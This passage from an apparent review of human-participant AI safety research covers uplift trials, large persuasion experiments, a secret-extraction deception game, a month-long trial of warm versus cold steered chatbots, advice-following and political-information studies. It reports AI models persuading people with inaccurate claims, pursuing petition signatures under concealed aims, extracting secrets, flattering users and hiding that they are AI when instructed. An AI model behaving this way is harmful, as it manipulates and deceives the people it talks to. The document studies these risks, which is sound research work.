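|---|---|
| Models that change during a trial; AI use in the comparison group | Engineers, with help from the developer |
| Unrealistic tasks; choice of attack route; standard for success | Subject experts |
| Expectations, effort and motivation | Behavioural scientists |
| Uneven skill with AI | Behavioural scientists, to design and validate a test of skill |
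| Withheld tasks and incentives to cheat | Behavioural scientists or economists |
| Groups too small to detect an effect | Statisticians, and a larger budget |

An engineer can block chatbots on a participant's laptop but can't stop the participant from using one on a phone at home, so the study's rules and incentives also matter. Choosing a comparison group takes a subject expert who knows what resources people have and someone who understands how people use those resources.

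METR's second trial shows most clearly why these trials need behavioural expertise. Developers chose which tasks to submit, so better software could only have improved the timing of those tasks. METR needed to know why developers withheld other work and what would persuade them to submit it. Higher pay may be part of the answer, since METR believes that its lower pay contributed to the problem.

Of the 16 studies covered in the interviews, 12 had subject experts on the team and eight had social scientists. Paskov and colleagues conclude that the field makes far too little use of medicine, psychology and economics, where such trials have long been run. The social scientist count groups psychologists with economists, so it may overstate how many teams had a behavioural scientist.

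More capable agents could make funders either more or less interested in trials with people. Once an agent can do the technical work of an attack, the uncertainty is about human behaviour, namely whether people will try, manage to set it up, and persist when it fails. But a funder could also decide that testing the agent alone is enough. RAND's retest cost less than $20 in model use and needed no recruits, while a trial with people takes months and may be out of date by the time it is published.

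## Persuasion and deception experiments

Human participants are harder to replace in persuasion research than in cyberattack trials, where a capable AI agent can make the novice unnecessary, because persuasion researchers want to measure a change in what someone thinks or does. These experiments are quick to run, since participants take part from home and a conversation lasts minutes. One study below involved 8,000 people over six days, whereas Active Site's laboratory trial took eight weeks.

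In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with UK adults about 707 political issues between December 2024 and May 2025. Across three experiments, 76,977 people gave a final rating, with 29,560 in the first, 27,605 in the second and 19,812 in the third. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* rounds the total to over 76,000, while Hackenburg and Margetts (2025), in *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, round it to nearly 77,000. Some accounts also give a figure of 91,000, which is the number of conversations and is higher because some people had more than one.

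### One participant's session

A hypothetical participant signs up through the recruitment platform Prolific. She passes a short writing test, reads in the consent form that she may talk to an AI model, and gives her age and other details. The software picks a political issue for her at random. She rates her agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100, and her ratings average 40. She then writes a few lines to explain her view.

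The software then decides, also at random, whether the participant will have a persuasive conversation. If so, it chooses the model and one of eight strategies, and determines whether the model receives information about her. The model has instructions to persuade her of a fixed position. She has to complete at least two turns and can continue up to ten. Afterwards she rates the same statements again, explains any change, answers questions about the conversation and reads a debriefing.

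If her second average is 52, the model may not have caused the whole 12-point change. She may have thought harder about the issue, or rated it carelessly the first time. The researchers therefore compare people who had persuasive conversations with a control group who did not. If the first group ends with an average of 58 and the control group with 49, the persuasive effect is 9 points. These numbers are invented, but the average effect in the study was 9.4 points.

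Some participants read a 200-word message written by a model instead of talking to one. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 points with OpenAI's GPT-4o and by 3.6 points with its GPT-4.5.

Paid participants may give a chatbot more attention than they would at home. Here, they received a fixed fee and had to complete only two turns, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. This suggests that participants found the conversations engaging once they had started, but not that they would have started them without pay.

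### Why the samples are so large

A study needs few people to show that AI persuades at all, but many to show that one model persuades better than another. Suppose, for illustration, that final ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a measure of how widely they spread around the average. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* points under the usual test of significance, the researchers need this many people in each group:

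*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the accepted 5 per cent rate of false alarms, and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. Detecting a 10-point difference takes about 100 people per group, while a 1-point difference takes about 10,000, because halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed.

Asking participants for a rating before the conversation reduces the number of people a study needs. If their starting attitudes have a correlation of 0.8 with their final ones (also an illustrative figure), the starting attitudes account for 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the variance in the final ratings. Researchers can adjust for that part and need only 36 per cent as many people, or about 3,600 per group. But detecting an effect of 0.43 points, which Hackenburg and colleagues measured for personalisation, would still take nearly 20,000 people per group.

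The design also uses each participant's data in several comparisons. For example, someone who talks to a model that is telling stories contributes to the comparisons of both models and strategies.

### What made the models persuasive

The first experiment compared 13 models of very different sizes. The second tested ways of training models to persuade, and the third applied the more successful method to leading commercial models.

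Both methods are forms of post-training, which a model receives after learning from a large body of general text. In one, the researchers fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In the other, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 replies and the reward model selected one.

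| Change | Effect on persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in initial training | +1.59 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 |
| Reward model, with open models | +2.32 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | +0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | +2.29 |
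| Personalisation | +0.43 |

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that post-training and prompting are likely to matter more in the near future than scale or personalisation. For scale, this depends on the size of the increase. Training computation varied more than 10,000-fold across the models in the study. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase, that implies a gap of over 6 points between the smallest and the largest. But increasing computation a hundredfold beyond the leading models of early 2025 would add only about 3.2 points on this estimate, slightly less than the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o.

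The evidence about the commercial models is weaker because their sizes are known only from outside estimates and OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed between the two versions. Among these models, size was not reliably linked to persuasiveness.

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Because anyone can download such a model, limiting only the largest commercial models would not be enough to contain persuasive AI. However, a manipulator would need data on how real people respond, and the researchers had to collect tens of thousands of conversations to get it.

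The researchers tried three methods of personalisation, and none added more than 1 point. This is reassuring for people who worry about political messages tailored to each voter, but the models received only a few facts about each person, such as their age, party and reasons for their opinion. The study did not test what a company could do with years of someone's private messages.

### More claims and more errors

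Models persuaded best when they made many factual claims. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views.

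Across the eight strategies, the number of claims correlated with persuasion at 0.76. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the correlation could be anywhere from negligible to almost perfect. The later study of expert persuaders found the same pattern in a new sample, which makes the link more credible.

The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81 per cent as more accurate than not. Accuracy generally fell as persuasion rose. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62 per cent of the time when it was told to use facts, and 78 per cent of the time otherwise. Its claims were also accurate less often than the older version's, by about 13 percentage points. In the conditions that a statistical model identified as most persuasive, the persuasive effect was 15.9 points and 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the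 usual share.

Two professional fact-checkers also rated 198 messages, and their accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with the AI's. All 198 came from the older GPT-4o, so this is weaker evidence that the AI rated the other 18 models' messages correctly.

The study suggests that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. AISI suggests that a model trying to make many claims may run out of reliable facts and start adding weaker ones. If so, persuasion and error both come from making many claims, and a model with access to better sources might persuade just as well with fewer mistakes.

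### From opinions to signatures

A 10-point change on a rating scale may not lead anyone to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people to sign real petitions. The two experiments involved 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both, with petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, the voting system and child poverty.

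The researchers instructed the models to win a signature without revealing that aim. The control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. Afterwards, anyone willing to sign could go to a separate page. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation and clicked to sign.

In the first experiment, the share of people who signed a petition was 12.8 percentage points higher after a persuasive conversation than in the control group, and people gave 8p more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. In the second experiment, the share who signed was 19.7 points higher. The second experiment used prompts designed to produce action, some newer models and different petitions, so the results don't show which of these changes produced the larger effect.

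The conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few conditions. By a standard approximation, the second estimate is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.6 to 0.8.

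The comparison of strategies is better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things. Instructing the model to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among supporters, who may need a reason to act now rather than more facts.

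The political study's ranking of models and methods is therefore a guide only to changing opinions, and a campaign that wanted signatures or donations might do better with a different ranking. The actions in the petition study also required little of participants, and people who will sign a petition during a paid survey may not vote or change a medical decision.

### AI against practised persuaders

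Attitude scores also need a human comparison. If a skilled campaigner could move people by 10 points, the main advantage of an AI that did the same would be its lower cost. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people talked by text to either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The first three experiments measured attitudes to UK policies, and the control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

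| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect on attitudes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | Three hours of live practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 16 hours of paid preparation in total | 9.7 |
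| Professional canvassers | 19 | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 |

AI shifted people's views by about 13 points. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the policy positions themselves, and the best performers could win up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. No human persuader's estimated effect exceeded the AI average.

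The AI wrote about 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and response time, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The AI's lead therefore seems to come mainly from how much it can write.

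Some of that lead comes from the experiment's rules. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human persuaders' messages, and the persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers would be faster. Speaking instead of typing would also narrow the gap in speed, and the canvassers might have done better on a doorstep.

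Participants were poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Warning users to be sceptical is therefore unlikely to be enough.

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser. The 18 canvassers came from a company that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. People who talked to the AI gave 21p more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more. The AI was about three times as effective, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. Giving cost participants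 money, although at most £1, so the result makes it harder to argue that people merely adjust a rating to please the researchers.

### How long the effects last, and whether they reach elections

In the political study, the researchers followed up with some participants a month later and found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. A month is short compared with a political campaign, so the September 2026 follow-up to the expert study is more informative. Hackenburg and colleagues got new ratings from 2,782 people, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on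 a new decision to give.

An effect that lasts ten months is unlikely to be just politeness towards the researchers, but 1.9 points is a small change for a 14-minute conversation. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day might have the effect renewed each time, or might stop listening. These experiments did not test repeated persuasion on the same subject, so they cannot show which.

None of the studies measured actual votes. An election result also depends on how many people have such conversations. If a campaign got 2 per cent of voters to talk to its AI, each of them moved by 10 points, and 40 per cent of the change lasted until polling day, average opinion across the electorate would move by 0.08 points. Rival campaigns could also use AI to argue the other side, whereas participants in these experiments heard only one side from the persuader. The danger would be greater if companies built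 persuasion into chatbots that people already use, because a campaign would then not need to attract an audience.

Gelman, Bullock and Sood (2026) give a more general reason for caution. They dispute research in which trivial influences, some barely related to politics, appear to change how people vote. Their criticism does not directly undermine the AI experiments, because a conversation full of claims about the issue is not a trivial influence. But it suggests that voters are harder to sway than many published studies imply, and that a large effect in a survey is not enough to predict one at the polls.

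### The deception game

In her 2025 talk, Gausen described an experiment in which 16,000 participants played social deduction games, where players try to work out what others are hiding. Participants had an incentive not to share information if their partner was an AI, whereas people in a persuasion study have no particular reason to resist. This made the experiment more like fraud or spying, where the target wants to keep what the other person is trying to get. She reported that AI systems were "superhuman" at extracting secrets from the participants.

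The game is a better guide to the danger of social engineering than the political study's attitude scores. A player who told an AI a secret acted against their own interest, whereas participants in the political study lost nothing by changing a rating.

It is less clear which ability the game measures, because a model could succeed by passing for a human, by getting people to talk, or by doing both. Gausen defined deception as deliberately and strategically misinforming a user, but a friendly question can draw out a secret without any lie. She gave no success rates for AI or people and did not name the models, and the UK institute does not appear to have published a paper on the game. Although the experiment was large, it is therefore much weaker public evidence than the persuasion studies.

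### Simulated users

Paying participants £12 an hour, the rate in the expert study, for 10,000 sessions of 20 minutes would cost £40,000 before the recruitment platform's fees. A second language model can play the user for much less. Researchers can then repeat the test whenever a company updates its model, without exposing anyone to manipulation.

Some deception research has used language models in place of human participants. In *Large Language Models as Misleading Assistants in Conversation* (2024), for example, one model tried to mislead another that played the user. The paper lists this as a limit on its conclusions about people and calls for later work with human participants.

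In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real ones. They asked people to rate their belief after every message from GPT-5, not just at the start and end. About half of the people barely changed their ratings. The rest changed theirs a good deal early on, then partly reverted.

Ordinary language models playing the user did not reproduce these patterns well. An AI judge gave their conversations 64.7 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80.0 for real people's. Moore and colleagues then built a simulator that tracks several linked beliefs and uses rules of probability to adjust them after each argument. It scored 81.3, but looking human to an AI judge is a lower standard than predicting how people would respond in a new experiment.

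The choice of simulator also changed which leading models appeared most persuasive. A company that tested its models on one simulated user could conclude that a model was safer than its rivals, even though a different simulator might reverse the order. Simulators are a poor basis for such comparisons until their results match each other and those from human participants.

Simulated users are still useful for checking whether a model tries to influence users. Models can also learn something about people from enough human data. In the political study, a reward model trained on real conversations picked replies that made open models more persuasive to new participants. But researchers can't use simulated users to measure whether people give away real money or what they think ten months later.

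Researchers can also use people to make automated tests more realistic. Before testing whether models admit to being AI, the AI Security Institute asked 784 people from 49 countries how they would find out whether they were talking to an AI. The participants typed or spoke 3,152 questions in five languages. Earlier tests had relied almost entirely on questions written by researchers or machines.

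### Who did the research and who paid

| Study | Institutions besides the UK institute | Funding named |
|---|---|---|
| Political persuasion | Oxford, the London School of Economics (LSE), Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | UK government, for computing; the Leverhulme Trust, for one of the researchers |
| Petitions | Oxford, Stanford and LSE | None |
| Expert persuaders | Oxford, Stanford and LSE | UK institute |
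| Deception game | None named in Gausen's talk | None; her team at the UK institute ran it |

Behavioural and social scientists had leading roles in the three published studies, unlike in the biology trials. Summerfield, the institute's research director, worked on all three. The political study also involved the psychologist Ben Tappin of LSE, the political scientist Helen Margetts of Oxford, and the cognitive scientist David Rand, then at MIT. The institute's engineers trained models and built the software that matched participants with persuaders.

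The papers do not show how much money, if any, went from the institute to the universities. Summerfield and Kobi Hackenburg, who is first author on all three papers, have posts at both Oxford and the institute. Government money may therefore support academics through joint appointments, which would not appear in a list of grants. The Leverhulme Trust, a charity that funds research across many disciplines, supported Tappin.

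The three studies had more than 98,000 participants in total, though some people may have taken part in more than one. Twelve researchers wrote the papers, and four of them (Hackenburg, Summerfield, Tappin and Luke Hewitt of Stanford) worked on all three.

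## Month-long trials and surveys of companionship, advice and information-seeking

A persuasion experiment can take ten minutes because people can report their opinions immediately. Attachment to a chatbot, or boredom with it, takes longer to develop. People may enjoy a friendly chatbot in the first conversation and find it irritating by the tenth, or they may come to depend on it and see less of their friends. Researchers can observe these changes only by bringing the same people back, which is why Gausen stresses that influence builds up over repeated exposure. A chatbot can give advice in one conversation, but people need time to act on it.

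The UK institute has run trials on companionship, advice and political information-seeking. In the companionship trial, participants talked to a chatbot every weekday for a month. In the advice trial, participants had one conversation and answered questions two or three weeks later. The information-seeking trial took a single session.

### A month with a warm or a distant chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes the companionship trial, which ran from April to June 2025 and involved 3,534 UK adults in two studies. In the main study, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 of them finished. In the second study, the other 1,506 talked to a chatbot once and answered a second questionnaire about a month later.

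The trial tested an idea from addiction research, that liking something and wanting it are separate processes. They usually go together, but a gambler may feel a growing urge to play while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues suspected that a chatbot behaving like a friend could have a similar effect.

They varied the chatbot's friendliness with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, it represents it internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations to push the model towards some kind of behaviour:

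*new activations* = *original activations* + *λ* × *steering vector*

The multiplier *λ* set how warm or distant the chatbot was. Kirk and colleagues trained the vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies, one warm and one distant, and applied it to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. At +1 the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. At 0 it behaved as usual, and at −1 it was cold and formal. The trial also used +0.5 and −0.5.

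A written instruction can also make a model friendly, but users can override it by asking for a different style. When simulated users did this halfway through a conversation, models given written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. The steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point, so participants were much less likely to change the behaviour they had been assigned.

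The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five settings. They also randomized whether the person would discuss emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot would remember earlier conversations. The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones in the main study.

| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Warm minus cold (points) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
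| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Relying on it between sessions | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.0 |

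### Whether people wanted it more as they liked it less

The warm chatbots' lead in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people growing to like the cold chatbots. Developers often train models on people's reactions to single conversations, but those reactions would overstate how much users will enjoy a warm chatbot after a month.

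The evidence on wanting is more mixed. Kirk and colleagues measured it mainly by asking participants each Friday how far they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. Sadness rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all settings, and faster with warmer chatbots. But most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot altogether, so some of it may be a reaction to the ending.

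Future intentions are better evidence because the researchers could adjust for participants' intentions before the trial. A month with a warm chatbot raised the intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points more than a month with a cold one (95 per cent interval 3.2 to 8.5). The difference in the single-conversation study was 1.3 points and not significant. Repeated contact therefore seems to strengthen the effect, although people who intend to seek AI companionship may not go on to use a companion app.

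At the end of the trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 per cent did so. The odds were about twice as high as among people who had only a single conversation, which implies that roughly 28 per cent of that group said goodbye. Warm chatbots did not get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones on average, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16 per cent felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 4 per cent at the other settings.

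Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by whether their liking and their sadness had risen or fallen. Twenty-three per cent liked the chatbot less but wanted it more, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. This figure means little on its own, because random changes in ratings would have put about a quarter of people in each of the four groups. The comparison between settings is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. For a warm chatbot combined with emotional conversations, the estimate was one more for every 11.

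Attachment was strongest at the moderate setting of +0.5, and people reacted less well to the warmest version. The researchers also had an AI grader score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Newer models were more relationship-seeking, and the median 2025 model matched a setting of about +0.28. Companies may therefore be approaching the level that produces the most attachment, though this inference depends on an AI grader and on a curve drawn through only five settings.

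### No measurable gain in wellbeing

Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing before and after the month. The researchers combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health, measured in standard deviations. Warm and cold chatbots had the same effect on emotional health (difference 0.00, interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health was 0.04, which was also not significant. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a warm chatbot, but this boost faded over the month.

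The intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but very small differences between warm and cold chatbots. They are weaker evidence on whether using a chatbot is better than not using one, because everyone in the main study used one. The closest comparison is with people in another study who talked to the chatbot once, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

The topic of conversation had a small effect on emotional health. After a month, people who discussed their emotions scored 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed policy. They were no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so Kirk and colleagues interpret the gap as a missed benefit rather than direct harm.

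Warmth may not be the only cause of the attachment, because the steering vector also made the model more sycophantic. On a standard test, its sycophancy score rose from 37 per cent at a setting of −1.5 to 89 per cent at +1.5, though participants experienced a narrower range. Some people may have become attached because the chatbot agreed with them, and a company could make its chatbot less sycophantic without making it colder.

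The trial also covered milder use than the kind that causes most concern. Participants came from the general population, talked for a few minutes a day, and had a button to report harm and a weekly debriefing. Someone in crisis who talks to a chatbot for hours every night could respond very differently, but researchers could hardly justify assigning anyone to do that.

### Following a chatbot's advice

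*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 UK adults. Most spent 20 minutes talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to the same model about hobbies. The researchers varied whether the instructions for the advice sessions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific actions, and whether they included the participant's personal details.

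Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of people in the advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent in the hobby group. Part of the gap may be because the chatbot gave more advice when people discussed their problems. The instruction about personal details raised the rate from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent, and the other two instructions made no clear difference.

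The hobby group is a good comparison for testing whether discussing a problem helps more than a pleasant chat. It can't show whether people trust a chatbot more than a friend, a doctor or a leaflet, because nobody received the same advice from another source. Participants may also have overstated how much they did, to please the researchers or because they misremembered.

More than 60 per cent of people said they had followed advice that an AI grader classed as high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. Luettgau and colleagues worry that users don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. But following high-stakes advice is a mistake only if the advice is bad, and in this trial it rarely was. An automated filter, trained on ratings by clinicians, career coaches and counsellors, replaced harmful messages before anyone saw them. The researchers later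 judged that 0.09 per cent of the model's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have received at least one. The trial therefore provides little evidence on whether people would recognise and reject dangerous advice.

Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups scored slightly lower than the hobby group on the study's wellbeing measure, by 0.09, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes on a problem. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. People whose chatbot had their personal details did a little better than those whose chatbot lacked them, but no better than the hobby group.

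People who followed the advice reported larger gains in wellbeing. This was equally true of people who followed advice about hobbies, so the difference may reflect the kind of person who acts on suggestions.

The researchers also checked whether the averages hid harm to individuals. In each group, around 6 to 8 per cent of people moved into the range that suggests depression or anxiety, or got noticeably worse, whether they had discussed a serious problem or a hobby. Without the hobby group for comparison, someone could easily have blamed the advice for all of the cases among people who discussed a serious problem.

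### Looking up politics with a chatbot

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined misinformation as a possible harm of chatbots. The researchers randomly assigned 1,147 UK residents to use a chatbot or a search engine. Each person rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, researched two of these topics, then rated the statements again. Ratings on the other two topics showed how much they would change without research.

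Research with either chatbots or search increased participants' belief in true statements and reduced their belief in false ones. The combined gain was 0.26 points on a seven-point scale, and the estimated difference between the two methods was only 0.02 points. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users.

The interval for that difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible, and they count the fact that the interval contains this whole range as evidence of equivalence. The usual test instead requires the interval to fit inside the range. The result is good evidence that chatbots did not leave people misinformed, but people could have learned anywhere from about a third less to about half more from chatbots than from search.

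In follow-up trials with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction changed how much people learned. In the institute's persuasion experiments, by contrast, chatbots moved opinions by around ten points out of 100. The results may differ because those experiments mainly measured support for policies, and a chatbot could persuade someone to support a policy without making them believe a false statement from a fixed list.

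The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that concern about chatbots and elections may be "somewhat exaggerated". This conclusion covers one country, a few models and short sessions. Publicising such a result was unusual for a body that exists to find risks, and it makes the institute's more worrying findings easier to trust.

### What surveys add to the trials

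A trial can show that warm chatbots increase the desire for AI companionship, but measuring how many people already want it takes a representative survey. A survey can't show how chatbots affect their users, because people choose whether to use them.

Before the companionship trial began, Kirk and colleagues asked the 2,028 people in the main study about their past use of AI. A third had used it for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, with 8 per cent doing so weekly and 4 per cent daily. Most of these people had used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, and only 5 per cent had used an app designed for companionship. This survey appears to be the one on emotional use in the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

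The sample matched the census on age, gender and race, but everyone in it had joined an online research platform and volunteered for a month of conversations with AI. People who dislike chatbots probably didn't sign up, so the true figures for the UK may be lower. Heavy users of AI were about 11 times as likely to have sought emotional support from it. Heavy use might lead people to confide in a chatbot, or people might use AI heavily because they need to confide, and one survey isn't enough to determine which.

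The wording of a question can also change the result. In the days after the July 2024 general election, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 eligible voters. When asked where they had got political information over the previous four weeks, 9 per cent named chatbots. When asked what they had used chatbots for, 32 per cent of chatbot users chose current affairs or political issues, or 13 per cent of the whole sample. The second question covered a broader subject, which may explain the gap. The institute publicised the higher figure, but a range of 9 to 13 per cent is a fairer summary.

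Surveys can also measure what people think is acceptable. The AI Security Institute's *Should AI systems behave like people?* reports a March 2024 poll that the institute ran with the company Deltapoll and that used answers from 1,498 adults. To offset people's tendency to agree with whatever a survey says, the institute gave half the respondents the reverse of each statement. For example, some read that it is acceptable to insult a chatbot, and others read that it is wrong.

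Respondents objected most strongly to relationships with AI. Sixty-five per cent opposed them even if they might ease loneliness, while 17 per cent were in favour. Sixty-one per cent opposed chatbots expressing joy or loneliness, although 52 per cent did not mind a chatbot saying it was "happy to help".

A year later, a third of the people in the companionship trial said they had used AI for emotional or social purposes. The samples and questions were different, so the results don't show that attitudes had softened. Many people may disapprove of a relationship with a chatbot but not count a conversation about a bad day as one.

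### Human questions and model answers

Two of the institute's 2026 studies address the same concerns but measure how models behave. *Ask don't tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) varied the wording of user messages to study sycophancy. Models were more sycophantic when the user made a statement instead of asking a question, sounded more certain, or wrote in the first person. Having the model turn a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling it not to be sycophantic.

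This study appears to have recruited no participants, so it can show that a model flatters a confident user, but not whether the user then makes a worse decision. Cheng (2025) found that sycophantic replies made participants more convinced that they were right, and that they trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots over time, cites later work in which repeated exposure to sycophantic advice affected people's satisfaction with their social lives.

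The second study, the benchmark *RealityTest* (2026), recruited 784 people to write or speak the questions they would use to find out whether they were talking to an AI. To choose realistic situations, the researchers first surveyed another 503 UK adults, of whom 63 per cent said they had at some point been unsure whether they were talking to an AI, mostly in customer service. Few respondents mentioned fraud, so the researchers added cases from online forums.

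Participants responded to imaginary situations and never talked to the models tested. The researchers put their questions to 17 text models and six speech models, then counted how often each disclosed that it was an AI. Among the text models, the rate ranged from 8 to 92 per cent. A single instruction never to disclose this cut the rate to between 3 and 27 per cent, even among the models with the highest rates.

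The human questions improved the test considerably. They were much more varied than machine-written ones, and their phrasing explained more of the variation in text models' answers (26 per cent) than the choice of model did (18 per cent). A benchmark with a few standard questions could therefore rank models wrongly. But only 31 per cent of the participants' responses asked directly whether they were talking to an AI. The main results use only those direct questions, so they don't cover indirect checks such as asking a suspected scammer for a video call.

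The first stage of *RealityTest* is human-participant research and the second is a test of models, so it belongs in a count of studies that recruited people but not in a count of those that measured effects on people.

### Whether this work goes beyond measuring threats

The AI Security Institute gives security reasons for studying ordinary users. Gausen defines influence as getting people to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not. She describes it as a weak link in other dangers, such as loss of control. When the institute published the 2024 survey, it warned that people could use human-like AI for fraud, and that users may be vulnerable to political or commercial manipulation. Its 2025 research agenda adds the concern that a system might undermine people's autonomy by steering them without their noticing.

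Some results are useful for both security and wellbeing. Participants in the companionship trial rated their comfort in sharing personal thoughts with the chatbot at an average of 68 out of 100, even though many of them used a version with a cold personality. Criminals could exploit that comfort to commit fraud, but it might also offer a way to reach people who won't talk to a therapist.

Other choices, such as measuring loneliness, are hard to explain by security alone. The advice trial used GPT-4o without instructing it to deceive anyone. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues justify the trial by the effect on human wellbeing worldwide. The researchers also designed the advice and political trials to detect benefits as well as harms.

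These studies therefore use human participants for more than investigating specific threats. Behavioural scientists led them, and they address questions that psychologists would ask without any security agency. They are less relevant to human oversight of AI. The political trial is the most relevant, because the researchers knew which statements were true and could measure whether people ended up with more accurate beliefs. In the advice trial, questions usually had no correct answer, so a high rate of following advice could reflect either good judgement or blind trust.

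Only 17 researchers worked on the companionship, advice and political trials, which had about 8,700 participants in total. They included collaborators from Oxford, Anthropic and Limbic AI, a mental health company. Kirk, Luettgau, Summerfield and Henry Davidson worked on all three trials.

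## Government grant calls and who received the money

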